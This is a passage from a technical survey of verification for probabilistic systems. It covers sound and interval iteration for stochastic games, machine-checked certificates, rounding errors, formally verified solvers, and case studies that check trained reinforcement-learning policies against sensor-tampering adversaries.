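Together, the tools without a guarantee finished all 16 games, while those with a guarantee finished 13. Two of the three unfinished games were the largest, with 14.6 and 17.1 million states, and the third was a larger version of ManyMec. PRISM-games could solve the two largest games because it can store a game symbolically, in a compressed form that exploits regularities, instead of listing every state. None of the guaranteed methods in the comparison did this.

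The report gives running times but not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the unguaranteed answers for those three games are right. There are no guaranteed answers to compare them with.

### Rounds saved by sound value iteration

Sound value iteration replaces the slow descent of the upper bound with a geometric series. Azeem and colleagues extended the method to games. They reported the number of rounds but not running times, because their implementation is a prototype and they were not trying to build a faster tool. On 40 benchmark games, the extended method needed fewer rounds than interval iteration in 10 cases, more in 10 and the same number in 20.

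The large savings occurred where play is likely to return to the same states, especially on the chain on which the usual stopping rule fails, where they grow with the chain's length. On the cloud model, interval iteration needed fewer rounds because deflating corrects many states at once. Results on MDPs were also mixed. The number of rounds fell from 215 to 22 on one property of a protocol that devices use to choose network addresses, but only from 9,452 to 8,723 for a consensus protocol, and it rose from 333 to 348 for a wireless network.

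The extra checks on actions and exits make each round take longer, so fewer rounds may not save time. The method looks most useful for models like the error handler, where value iteration would need hundreds of thousands of rounds, and less useful as a general replacement for value iteration.

### Default settings

Guaranteed methods help only if the user selects them. Baier and colleagues added interval iteration to all four of PRISM's computation engines in 2017, but according to Azeem and colleagues, value iteration remained the default in both PRISM and Storm.

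Storm has long offered alternatives. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) lists techniques against premature stopping and exact arithmetic on fractions among its features. According to the paper, Storm offers many methods because no single one works best on all models, and knowledgeable users can pick among them, though others may not realize they have a choice.

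Storm did not handle stochastic games at that time. Tempest, which is built on Storm, does, but it competed in 2023 without a guarantee.

| Tool | Models | Method by default or in the 2023 comparison | Alternatives with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Markov chains, MDPs | value iteration | interval iteration |
| Storm | Markov chains, MDPs | value iteration | sound methods, exact arithmetic |
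| PRISM-games | games | value iteration | interval iteration and others, in an extension |
| Tempest | games | value iteration | none in the comparison |
| PET | games | interval iteration | already guaranteed |

The Modest Toolset contains both mcsta, which analyses the complete model, and modes, which samples runs, so two of its results can have different guarantees even for the same model and property.

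In a safety report, "computed with PRISM, tolerance 0.000001" could describe either of the two answers for the error handler, 0.328597 or 0.687089. The report therefore also has to name the method, and preferably give both the lower and upper bounds.

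## Machine-checked proofs and certificates

A reader who has only the two bounds from a safety report must trust the program that computed them. A reader who also has the model and the upper bound's value for every state can check the upper bound independently with one round of Bellman updates.

### Fixed point induction

Let x assign a number between 0 and 1 to every state, and let B(x) be the result of one Bellman update on x. If B(x) ≤ x in every state, then x is an inductive upper bound, and it is at least the value V in every state.

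The proof compares x with the rounds L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on of value iteration from below. L₀ is 1 at unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. An update always gives unsafe states the number 1, so x must be 1 there too, and L₀ ≤ x. If Lₙ ≤ x for some n, then

$$L_{n+1}=B(L_n)\le B(x)\le x$$

The first inequality holds because lowering the numbers at the successors cannot raise their average, minimum or maximum. Every round therefore stays at or below x, and so does their limit, V.

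This proof does not depend on which player moves in which state, because minima and maxima both preserve the order. The updates of an MDP contain only one of these operations, and those of a turn-based game contain both. Hartmanns and Kaminski call the principle Park induction. Chatterjee and colleagues, who base their certificates for MDPs on it, call it fixed point induction and derive it from a general theorem of Knaster and Tarski about order-preserving operations.

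In the chase round the pillar, where the value is 0.2 in both states, four candidates fare as follows:

| x at R | x at P | R after update | P after update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | accepted |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | accepted |
| 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.195 | rejected |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.25 | rejected |

Suppose a safety requirement limits the risk to 0.25. The first row proves that the robot can meet it. The verifier doesn't need a lower bound or a small gap, and the proof holds even if 0.21 came from a faulty program or a lucky guess.

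The last row shows that a bound can fail the check and still be true. Both numbers are above 0.2, so the bound is true, but the update raises P from 0.22 to 0.25. Further updates don't help because they only swap the two numbers. Optimistic value iteration guesses upper bounds and tests them in this way. Hartmanns and Kaminski concede that it may never stop, because a true bound may never become inductive, but it stopped on every benchmark they tried. The version for turn-based games in *Optimistic and Topological Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2022) keeps the smaller of the old and new numbers in each state after a failed check. In the chase, that gives 0.22 for both states, which passes.

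### Certified, refuted or undecided

A verifier with only an upper bound cannot determine whether the limit can be met when the bound exceeds it. In the chase, 0.3 is an inductive upper bound, but it does not show that the robot can keep the risk below 0.25. The robot might be unable to, or the bound might be loose. A lower bound can distinguish these cases.

Given a risk limit r and the bounds L and U at the starting state, there are three possible verdicts. If U ≤ r, the controller can keep the risk within the limit, and the claim is certified. If L > r, the adversary can push the risk above the limit whatever the controller does, and the claim is refuted. Otherwise the limit lies between the bounds and the claim is undecided. These are the verdicts for the chase after 3 and 16 rounds of interval iteration:

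| Risk limit | Round 3: L = 0.1, U = 0.2125 | Round 16: L = 0.1992, U = 0.200002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | certified | certified |
| 0.2 | undecided | undecided |
| 0.15 | undecided | refuted |
| 0.05 | refuted | refuted |

When a claim is undecided, the value and the limit both lie between L and U, so they differ by at most the precision gap. For a limit of 0.01 and a gap of 0.001, the verifier therefore certifies the claim if the value is at most 0.009 and refutes it if the value is above 0.011. The main benefit of adding a small gap to an upper bound is that one can work out these ranges before the computation starts.

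The gap between the lower bound L and the upper bound U has to be small enough for the limit being checked. If the limit is 0.00001 and the gap is 0.001, the claim may be undecided even when the true risk is a tenth of the limit. If a tool prints only the midpoint of its interval, readers can't tell whether the claim was decided. With L = 0.0092 and U = 0.0102, the midpoint of 0.0097 is below a limit of 0.01, but the claim is undecided because the limit lies between L and U.

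If the limit is exactly 0.2, no number of rounds is enough to decide the claim about the chase, because U approaches 0.2 without reaching it. In principle, a small enough gap would resolve even such ties. Asadi and Chatterjee use the fact that in a game with simultaneous moves, a value that differs from a rational limit must differ by some minimum amount. If the gap is smaller than this and the claim is still undecided, the value equals the limit. But the minimum can be doubly exponentially small, so in practice an engineer would do better to change the limit or the controller.

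### Why lower bounds need a ranking function

Lower bounds should be checked too, because a wrong refutation can lead a team to throw away a good controller. It is unsound to accept x as a lower bound just because no update lowers it. This test only shows that x is at or below the greatest solution of the Bellman equations, which can be above the true value. In the chase, 0.3 would pass as a lower bound and refute a limit of 0.25 that the robot can meet.

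Chatterjee and colleagues close this hole with a *ranking function*, which gives every state a whole number or infinity as its rank. Unsafe states have rank 0. In an MDP where only the adversary chooses, a checker accepts x as a lower bound under these conditions:

1. No Bellman update lowers x.
2. Every other state of finite rank has an action that can lead to a state of lower rank, and the average of x after this action is at least x in the current state.
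3. Every state where x is above 0 has a finite rank.

The earlier MDP with states s and t, where the true risk is 1/2, illustrates this. From s, the adversary can only move to t. From t, it can return to s or strike. A strike causes a collision, ends the run safely or leaves the system at t, each with probability 1/3.

Suppose x is 1/2 in both states. After a strike, x averages 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2, so the strike satisfies the second condition. The strike can also lead directly to a collision. State t gets rank 1, s gets rank 2, and the checker accepts.

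Now suppose x is 1 in both states. No update lowers it, since s and t keep each other at 1. But the average of x after a strike is now only 2/3, so going back to s is the only action left for t. Each state's rank must then exceed the other's. No finite ranks satisfy this, so the checker rejects the false bound.

The conditions suffice because the ranks define a policy for the adversary. If the adversary always takes the actions from the second condition, play reaches, with probability 1, either a collision or states from which that policy can no longer cause one. In those states, x is 0. Since x does not fall on average along the way, the probability of a collision is at least the initial value of x.

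If only the controller chooses, the second condition is stricter. *Every* action must be able to lead to a lower rank, because otherwise the controller would pick an action that avoids the unsafe states. But the checker no longer has to compare averages for individual actions.

Proving that a system is safe takes less work than proving that it is dangerous, which also requires ranks. The simple test without ranks is enough to prove that the risk is at most 0.01 or, equivalently, that the probability of staying safe is at least 0.99.

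### Certificates from Storm

Chatterjee and colleagues want certificates because a model checker can contain programming errors, use an algorithm that its developers wrongly believe to be sound, accumulate rounding errors, or rely on an outside library that has any of these problems. A certificate guards against all of them because the certificate checker tests Storm's numbers regardless of how Storm found them. The checks also helped Chatterjee and colleagues find errors in their own new code while they were adding certificates to Storm.

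The checker is written in Isabelle/HOL, a *proof assistant* in which a user states definitions and theorems and gives the main steps of each proof. A small trusted core then verifies each proof down to the axioms. Isabelle can also turn definitions into executable code, so the checker can be run and has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a false bound. It calculates with exact fractions.

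Storm certified 396 of the 447 benchmark problems. Exact strategy iteration produces a certificate with almost no extra computation, because exact values pass the update test in both directions.

Running the verified checker as well as computing the certificate pushed some more problems over the time or memory limit and roughly doubled the running time of the rest. The checker took a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for models with up to a million. Reading the files was the main bottleneck.

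The machine-checked proof does not cover the translation of a model description into an MDP, or the writing and reading of files. If Storm translates a description into the wrong MDP, the checker will correctly certify a bound for that MDP, but not for the model described.

The Farkas certificate, an older kind, establishes only that the probability at the starting state is above or below one threshold, whereas a fixed point certificate gives bounds for all states. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) builds on Farkas certificates to certify several requirements at once, for example that a server answers every request with probability above 0.9 and fails with probability below 0.01. The paper also certifies the division of an MDP into maximal end components. Interval iteration depends on this division,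 so an error in it could make every number computed afterwards wrong.

### Certificates for turn-based games

In 2025, Chatterjee and colleagues left games to future work. Fixed point induction already covers upper bounds for games, and interval iteration for turn-based games produces an inductive upper bound in every round. One open question was how to certify a particular policy, such as a trained network, rather than the best possible controller.

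Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*, prove a theorem that covers this case. Their certificate is an assignment x with the following properties:

- x is 1 at every unsafe state and at most the risk limit at the start.
- In the adversary's states, no action leads to an average of x above its current number.
- In the controller's states, the average of x under the policy's own action probabilities is not above its current number.

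If these conditions hold, the policy keeps the risk within the limit against every adversary, including one that randomises or remembers the whole history. The controller's policy may also use memory, but then the last condition must hold after every history that can occur. A certificate always exists for a memoryless policy that meets the limit.

The trained network in the chase dodges with probability 0.99 and otherwise dashes. Dashing has a risk of 0.3. If x is 0.21 in both states, the average after the network's move is 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.21 = 0.2109. This exceeds 0.21, so the bound that certifies the best controller fails for the network. With x = 0.3, the average is 0.3 and the certificate passes.

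One certificate usually fits many policies. In the paper's main example, a robot starts at one of two places and takes either a safe path to a factory or a risky one, on which it gets stuck forever with probability 0.5. The risk of getting stuck must not exceed 0.25. One certificate sets x, the upper bound on this risk, to 0.25 at both starting places, 0 at the factory and 1 where the robot is stuck. A policy that takes the risky path with probability p satisfies this certificate if 0.5p ≤ 0.25, so p can be at most 0.5. A second certificate sets x to 0 at both starting places, the tightest possible bound, and permits only the safe path.

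A loose upper bound is therefore an advantage here, because it lets the robot adapt when the risky path is shorter and time is running out. Baier and colleagues use a linear program to find a certificate that permits as much as possible within the limit. A shield can use such a certificate as its rule for allowing or blocking actions.

Refuting a claim about a game requires a certificate for the adversary, including a proof that the adversary makes progress towards a collision. For objectives that require progress, the same paper adds rules about which actions a player must keep taking and which it may take only finitely often. These rules serve the same purpose as ranks in an MDP. The paper's implementation is a proof of concept.

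### How rounding breaks a correct bound

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but fast solvers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. Suppose a state leads to a collision with probability 1/3 and otherwise to a safe end, and a computer rounds to the nearest three-decimal number. The lower and upper bounds on the risk both become 0.333, so the upper bound is false because it is below the true risk of 1/3. Double precision, the usual format, has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its nearest number to 1/3 is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ too low.

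An error of that size can recur at every move. If rounding makes every update too low by up to d, and play lasts T moves on average, the upper bound can be too low by as much as d × T. In double precision, d is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ for numbers between 1/2 and 1. On the 41-state chain on which the usual stopping rule fails, play lasts about 1.6 million moves, so the total error is below 10⁻¹⁰. On the same kind of chain with 101 states, it could reach 0.09, so rounding does the most damage in models that also converge slowly.

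*Directed rounding* fixes this problem. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic lets a program choose whether the processor rounds results up or down. Interval iteration rounds U up and L down in every operation. In the example, this gives 0.334 and 0.333, both correct bounds. The bounds stay correct however large the rounding error is, because the error only widens the gap between them, which the user can see.

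Rounding each operation in a safe direction makes the final result safe only if the operations preserve order. Multiplication may not preserve order when negative numbers are involved. For example, −2 is a lower bound on 1, but (−2) × (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound on 1 × 1. Bellman updates for probabilities never involve negative numbers, so the method works. The transition probabilities must also be rounded in a safe direction. A probability of 0.1, for instance, has no exact binary representation, so a program has to store it rounded up for U and rounded down for L.

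With directed rounding to three decimals, the gap in the example can never fall below 0.001, so a program with a tolerance of 0.0005 would run forever.

Directed rounding does not guarantee that a bound passes an exact checker, since a bound can be true without being inductive. When Chatterjee and colleagues ran interval iteration with ordinary rounding, many of its certificates were invalid. Directed rounding produced significantly more valid ones. Their other remedy, *smoothing*, replaces each value with a weighted average of the old value and the updated one. The bounds then keep moving in small steps instead of stalling where rounding errors determine whether they pass the check. The best variant of interval iteration combined directed rounding with an average weighted 5% to the old value and 95% to the new one. Smoothing slows convergence, which is one reason interval iteration takes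 longer when it also produces certificates.

### Interval iteration proved correct down to LLVM

One can prove the solver correct instead of checking each result. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) did this for interval iteration in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*. They had reason to distrust both paper proofs and testing, because the published pseudocode for sound value iteration contains an omission that shows up on only 1 of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. The model checker mcsta's implementation of interval iteration for expected totals also failed to converge on some inputs.

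Kohlen and colleagues started with the mathematical version of the algorithm, which uses real numbers. In Isabelle, they proved that L never exceeds the true probability and U never falls below it. They also proved that the bounds converge once the end components are eliminated, and confirmed Haddad and Monmege's limit on the number of rounds. The original paper had asserted, without details, that every policy in the reduced MDP has a counterpart with the same risk in the original MDP. Kohlen and colleagues replaced this step with a simpler and more precise argument.

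Next, they turned the algorithm into a program in steps. One step replaced real numbers with double-precision numbers, rounded down for the lower bound L and up for the upper bound U. Another replaced abstract sets of states and actions with the arrays that mcsta uses. The last produced code in LLVM, a low-level language that compilers for C and Rust also produce. For each step, Isabelle checked that the new version still met the specification of the old one. The final theorem is that, for every well-formed input, the two arrays the program returns bound the true probability in every state from below and above.

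The theorem holds no matter when the program stops, because both bounds are valid after every round. Kohlen and colleagues could therefore leave the stopping test out of the soundness proof. A mistake in that test might cause the program to return a wide interval, but the interval would still contain the true value.

Kohlen and colleagues built the verified program into mcsta and ran it on 49 benchmark problems with 1 million to 100 million states and a tolerance of one millionth. All 49 runs converged within ten minutes. Verified programs are often orders of magnitude slower than ordinary ones, but this one was about as fast as two unverified versions, one with ordinary rounding and one with directed rounding. It used about 20% more memory than the version with ordinary rounding, which they attribute to the way mcsta manages memory rather than to the proof.

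The ordinary version gave the same answers within the tolerance, so the proof changed no verdicts on these problems. The number of rounds differed only on Haddad and Monmege's chain, where slow convergence makes rounding matter more.

Several parts remained unverified:

- mcsta's own code reads the model description and builds the MDP. If the result is not well-formed, the theorem does not apply.
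- Preprocessing, including the removal of end components, also runs in unverified code. Kohlen and colleagues proved the mathematics of this step but had not yet produced an efficient verified program for it. Overlooking an end component would only leave U too high, whereas merging the wrong states could change the risk itself.
- A short piece of code converts mcsta's exact fractions into floating-point numbers.
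- Nobody has proved that the bounds converge in floating-point arithmetic. The program therefore has a limit on the number of rounds, which Kohlen and colleagues set to 10 million. None of the 49 runs reached it.

The proof also ends at the LLVM code, so a user still relies on the compiler and the processor.

### Checking the result or verifying the solver

The two approaches differ in what they prove and in how large a model they can handle:

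| | Certificates from Storm | Verified solver in mcsta |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked part | the checker | the iteration |
| Arithmetic | exact fractions in the checker | double precision with directed rounding |
| Model size | usually under a minute up to 100,000 states, usually out of time above 10 million | tested on 1 million to 100 million states |
| Main unverified parts | building the MDP, writing and reading files | building the MDP, preprocessing, converting probabilities |

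The sizes are not strictly comparable, because the times for Storm include building the model and those for mcsta cover only the iteration.

According to Kohlen and colleagues, the main advantage of certificates is that developers can rewrite an unverified solver as often as they like without changing the checker. Changing a verified solver requires changing its proof too. Certificates are also useful when a company computes the bound and a regulator checks it, because the regulator needs only the model, the certificate and its own checker. But the checker has to read the entire model and a number for every state, which limits its speed.

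Both tools handle only MDPs, but they can still check a learned policy, because fixing the trained network's policy turns the game into an MDP. In the chase, either tool could establish that the network's risk is at most 0.3, up to the chosen tolerance. To establish the best controller's risk of 0.2, a verifier would need a certificate for the game itself.

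## Case studies of learned policies under attack

A model checker can verify a trained policy using only the action the network picks in each state. If the policy is memoryless and the model has finitely many states, a program can run the network once per state and record the action, after which the weights are no longer needed. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool of the same name that does this for the model checker Storm. The tool starts in the initial state, runs the network to get an action, adds the states to which this action can lead, and repeats the process for each new state until no more appear. A bigger network only makes each run slower. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same approach to policies in which a language model picks the actions.

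The verified policy has to match the one on the real machine. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) handles randomised policies by always taking the most probable action. In the chase round the pillar, this would turn the network that dodges with probability 0.99 into one that always dodges, and the computed worst-case risk would be 0.2 instead of the real network's 0.3. A network can also pick an action that is unavailable in the current state. According to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), COOL-MC then takes the first available action in alphabetical order. The result holds for a real machine only if the machine follows the same rule.

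### An adversary that alters observations

So far the adversary has been a second machine, but it can also be someone who tampers with the sensors. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this adversary as showing the policy a false state. The policy chooses its action from the false state, but the action's effect depends on the true one. The same model covers the worst case of ordinary measurement noise.

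Suppose a robot approaches its dock step by step, and its network's only input is the measured distance. The robot advances when the reading is 2 or more and tries to dock when it is 1 or less. The adversary can change the reading by 1.

| True distance | Possible readings | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | advance to 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | advance to 1, or try to dock and miss (stays at 2) |
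| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | dock safely, or advance and ram the dock (collision with probability 0.3, otherwise docked) |

With correct readings, the robot advances to distance 1 and docks, so the risk is 0. The adversary can raise the risk to 0.3 by reporting a distance of 2 when the true distance is 1. The model is an MDP because only the adversary still has choices, which are the actions that a false reading can trigger.

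This MDP has an end component at distance 2, where the adversary can report a distance of 1 forever and the robot keeps reaching for a dock that is too far away. Since the controller has no choices left, collapsing the end component is enough to lower the upper bound at that distance from 1 to 0.3.

Suppose a model has 10,000 states and the adversary can change one whole-number reading by up to 2. Each state then has five possible observations, so the adversary has at most 50,000 choices across all states. Observations that trigger the same action count only once, so a network with four actions leaves at most 40,000 choices. If every false observation is also one of the 10,000 states, the program needs to run the network only 10,000 times.

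### Policies with memory

A policy with memory may react differently to the same reading at different times, so the model's state must include the memory. With 10,000 states and a memory that can hold four values, there are up to 40,000 combinations, and the adversary has up to 200,000 choices. This works only if the memory is small. A recurrent neural network's memory is a list of real numbers, which can take far too many values to enumerate.

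Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, ask how unreliable a sensor can become before a policy with finite memory performs unacceptably. Their adversary can change the probability of each reading by up to δ. A larger δ can only help the adversary, so their algorithm finds the largest tolerable δ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

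The verification result depends on whether the adversary may take the policy's memory into account. In one example, a rover can cross a corridor if the sand is large-grained and smooth or small-grained and angular. Suppose the sand is large-grained and angular, which would trap the rover. If the rover has measured the grain size correctly, a false reading of "smooth" sends it into the corridor. If it has mistaken the grains for small ones, the same false reading keeps it out. An adversary that must use one error rate for all texture readings can't make the harmful error more likely without doing the same for the protective one. With access to the rover's memory, it can falsify the reading only when that does harm.

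The adversary with knowledge of the memory is more powerful, so any δ that is tolerable against it is also tolerable against the weaker one. It is also easier to analyse. Kraske and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for it, whereas their algorithm for fixed error rates may take exponential time. They prove both algorithms sound assuming that the policy's values are exact, but their implementations use near-optimal approximations, and the approximation error could change the verdict for a policy that only just meets the threshold. The implementations handle tens of thousands of states.

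### Leaving the controller's choices open

Finding the best controller is a different problem from checking a given one. If the adversary acts on the environment and the controller sees the true state, the model is a stochastic game, and algorithms for such games apply. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, the adversary picks the transition probabilities from a given set after each action. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) similarly derives stochastic parity games from control systems whose dynamics are partly unknown.

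If the adversary alters observations, the controller can no longer observe the true state, and the game algorithms do not apply. Even when the adversary's policy is fixed, the controller's problem is a partially observable MDP, according to *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024). Finding an optimal policy for such a model is undecidable in the worst case. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that an optimal policy that depends only on the current observation may not exist. For this kind of attack, checking a trained network is therefore much easier than computing the best one.

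### A taxi with a false fuel gauge

The most direct test of trained networks against such an adversary is from 2022. Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, trained networks for several small environments, let an adversary alter one reading by 1 or 2, and had Storm compute the worst case. They compared it with attacks that use the network's gradient, a common way of finding harmful changes to an input. The numbers in the last three columns are increases in the probability of the unsafe event:

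| Environment | Altered reading | Unsafe event | Gradient attack, same reading | Gradient attack, all readings | Worst case, same reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | fuel, by up to 2 | tank runs empty with a passenger aboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Taxi | "done" flag, by 1 | taxi drives around forever with a passenger aboard | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Stock market | selling price, by 1 | bankruptcy | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
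| Collision avoidance | obstacle's position, by 1 | collision within 100 moves | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Smart grid | non-renewable energy, by 1 | blackout within 100 moves | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

In the first three rows, the risk without an attack is 0. Testing the stock-trading network with gradient attacks alone would have shown a risk of at most 0.08, although the worst case is 0.81. In the last two rows, the gradient attack on all readings causes a slightly higher risk than the worst case, but only because it may alter every reading.

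The paper gives the risk without an attack as 0.1 for the collision and 0.2 for the blackout. These figures must be wrong, since an increase of 0.98 from 0.2 would take the probability above 1. The worst-case risks are 0.87 and 0.97, so the risks without an attack must be about 0.01 and 0.02.

Gross and colleagues report using a development version of Storm 1.7.1 but don't give the number of states, the solution method or the stopping rule. The stopping rule hardly matters for the collision and the blackout, because 100 Bellman updates give the exact probability of either event within 100 moves, apart from rounding. The taxi and the stock market have no time limit, so if their results come from value iteration, they are lower bounds, which can show that a network is vulnerable but not that it is robust.

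The difference matters in another test, where falsifying the "done" flag could not make the taxi drive around forever without a passenger, according to the reported worst-case probability of 0.00. This figure is exact if Storm found by graph search that no sequence of false readings can have this effect. If the figure came from an iteration that stopped early, it doesn't rule the effect out. The paper doesn't make clear which method produced it.

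As a defence, the same study trained the network for 5,000 more episodes under the attack on the "done" flag, after which that attack had no effect. But gradient attacks on each of the other readings now raised the probability of the same failure from 0 to 1. Training against one attack can make a network more vulnerable to others, so a verifier has to repeat the whole computation after each round of training.

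### Three bridges over twenty years

More recent case studies with COOL-MC use larger models, but some don't include an adversary. Gross (2026), in a later paper also titled *COOL-MC*, trained a network to maintain three bridges for 20 years on a limited budget. Each year, the network chooses no action, minor maintenance, major maintenance, or replacement for each bridge. The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. The Markov chain for the trained network has only 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, because the network's choices never lead to the other states.

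Storm 1.7.0 computed a probability of 0.0355 that a bridge fails. In the full MDP, the best possible policy would reduce this to 0, so the risk comes from the learned policy, not the task. Because the state includes the current year and each run ends after 20 years, a fixed number of updates gives the exact answer, apart from rounding. However, the deterioration rates are largely invented, and this affects the computed probability far more than any stopping rule could.

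Gross also changed the network's input by grading the condition of bridge 1 on three levels instead of ten, and the risk went from 0.03547 to 0.03542. This shows that the network doesn't need precise ratings for that bridge, but not that it could withstand an inspector who reports the most harmful false rating every year. The coarser grades are a fixed distortion, so the model remains a Markov chain, but the inspector's choices would make it an MDP. According to *COOL-MC: Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Platelet Inventory Management* (2026), COOL-MC can also analyse such attacks, which could be used to test the effect of errors in counting blood supplies.

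In the November 2026 paper on weight-space programming, a language model writes a network's weights without any training, and the model checker Storm checks the result. In one run, the language model revised a network until it agreed with a set of optimal actions in 98.4% of states, but the revised network violated a safety requirement about fuel reserves. After one round of feedback from Storm, the network met the requirement again. Agreement with good actions in nearly all states is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the remaining states may be the dangerous ones. Gross describes Storm's probabilities as correct up to a small numerical error, which matters only if the probability is close to the required limit.

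### The abstraction gap

Angles and speeds are real numbers, so a model of a pendulum or a car has infinitely many states. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) merges these states into finitely many blocks, each of which covers a range of values for every variable. The network may pick different actions in different parts of a block, so the algorithm splits the block until it can prove that the network picks the same action throughout each piece. The model doesn't record which piece the system is in, so the adversary may choose the piece.

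The resulting upper bound is sound because the adversary can always choose the piece that contains the true state, but it may be loose because the adversary can also choose pieces that the system would never be in at that moment.

Bacci and Parker tested the method on a pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole. They assumed that each action runs twice by mistake with probability 0.2. The adversary represented only the missing information, not a hostile opponent. For failures within 7 moves, the pendulum model had up to 160,000 states at first and about 225,000 after 50 rounds of further splitting. The splitting lowered many of the bounds and let them prove more starting positions safe. They solved the models with PRISM and needed no stopping rule, because seven updates give an exact result.

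In 2022, they extended the method to networks that randomise. The probability of an action may then vary within a piece, say from 0.2 to 0.3, and the model records this interval instead of a single number. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call such a model an *interval MDP*. One of their networks controls a paddle that has to keep a ball bouncing. The following bounds on the risk that the ball stops within 20 moves all concern the same network and the same starting positions:

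| Shape of the blocks | New blocks absorbed into earlier ones | Abstract states | Upper bound on the risk | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Octagons | yes | 6,273 | 0.0 | 33 |
| Rectangles | no | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Octagons | no | 16,837 | 0.0 | 111 |

The analysis with octagons proves that the risk is 0, so the bound of 0.63 is entirely due to the abstraction with rectangles, which produced large blocks that overlapped with the unsafe region. More iterations would not help, because the solver's answer for the abstract model is already exact. A tool could therefore report a precision gap of zero and still be off by 0.63. The number of blocks is also a poor guide to the quality of the bound, since the model with the worst bound is larger than the smallest one that gives the right answer.

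For an adaptive cruise control network, the upper bound on the risk of hitting the car in front within 7 moves ranged from 0.62 to 0.031, depending on the abstraction. The method gives no lower bound, so nobody knows how far the actual risk is below 0.031. In the 2020 version, for example, a block counts as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe, so even the most favourable choices can overstate the risk.

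### Bounds on both sides from a game

A lower bound would show how much of an upper bound is due to the abstraction. Computing one requires separating the real adversary's choices from those that exist only because states were merged. Hensel and colleagues warn that mixing the two gives very loose bounds. Separating them turns the abstract model into a stochastic game, even if the original model was an MDP.

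Suppose a block contains two positions, and in each the adversary can leave a sensor reading alone or falsify it. These are the resulting risks:

| Position | True reading | False reading | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| y | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An extra player now picks the position, and then the adversary picks the reading. If the extra player tries to raise the risk, it reaches 0.30. If the extra player tries to lower the risk, it picks y, but the adversary still falsifies the reading, and the risk is 0.25. The worst-case risk in the block therefore lies between 0.25 and 0.30. If a single player made both choices, the lower bound would be 0.01, and the interval would be almost useless.

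For the upper bound, the adversary and the extra player have the same aim, so they act as one player and an MDP is enough. For the lower bound, they have opposite aims, so the solver has to handle a game and may need to use deflating. If the controller's choices are also open, the upper bound requires a game too, since the controller and the extra player then have opposite aims.

The reported interval includes error from both the abstraction and the solver. If the solver computes each bound with a precision gap of at most 0.001, the interval in the example is at most 0.052 wide, of which 0.05 is due to the abstraction. Even with perfect arithmetic, the verifier could not decide whether the risk is within a limit of 0.28 unless it put x and y in separate blocks.

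Storm automates this by solving the game, returning the bounds if they are close enough, and otherwise splitting blocks and trying again. *MeGARA* (2014) describes a related method and explains where to split. If the bounds differ, the policies that attain them must differ in at least one abstract state, so the algorithm looks for states where the policies differ and the bounds are far apart. *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (2011) uses four games on the same abstract model to obtain lower and upper bounds on both the smallest and largest probability of reaching a target.

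### Supermartingale certificates

One can also prove an upper bound for infinitely many states without merging them. Mathias Lechner, Đorđe Žikelić, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger developed such a method for neural controllers. It uses a *supermartingale*, a quantity that does not increase on average from one move to the next.

Suppose a robot moves along a cliff. Each move takes it one step away from the edge with probability 0.8 and one step towards it with probability 0.2. There is no limit to how far away it can get, so a program cannot list all states. Now give distance d the number V(d) = 4^(5−d). At the start, five steps from the edge, V is 1, and at the edge it is 1,024. The average after a move is

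$$0.8\cdot\tfrac14V(d)+0.2\cdot4V(d)=V(d)$$

V is never negative and its average stays at 1, so the probability that it ever reaches 1,024, and with it the risk of falling, is at most 1/1,024. The argument also works against an adversary that chooses the probability of a step towards the edge for each move, as long as that probability never exceeds 0.2. Dividing V by 1,024 gives an inductive upper bound, so the proof is a form of fixed point induction.

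*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a general version of this result, in which a certificate guarantees that the system reaches its goal and avoids the unsafe states with probability at least 1 − 1/β. In the cliff example, β is 1,024. Reaching a goal requires a stronger condition than only avoiding unsafe states because the robot must also make progress towards the goal, much as lower bounds in MDPs require ranks.

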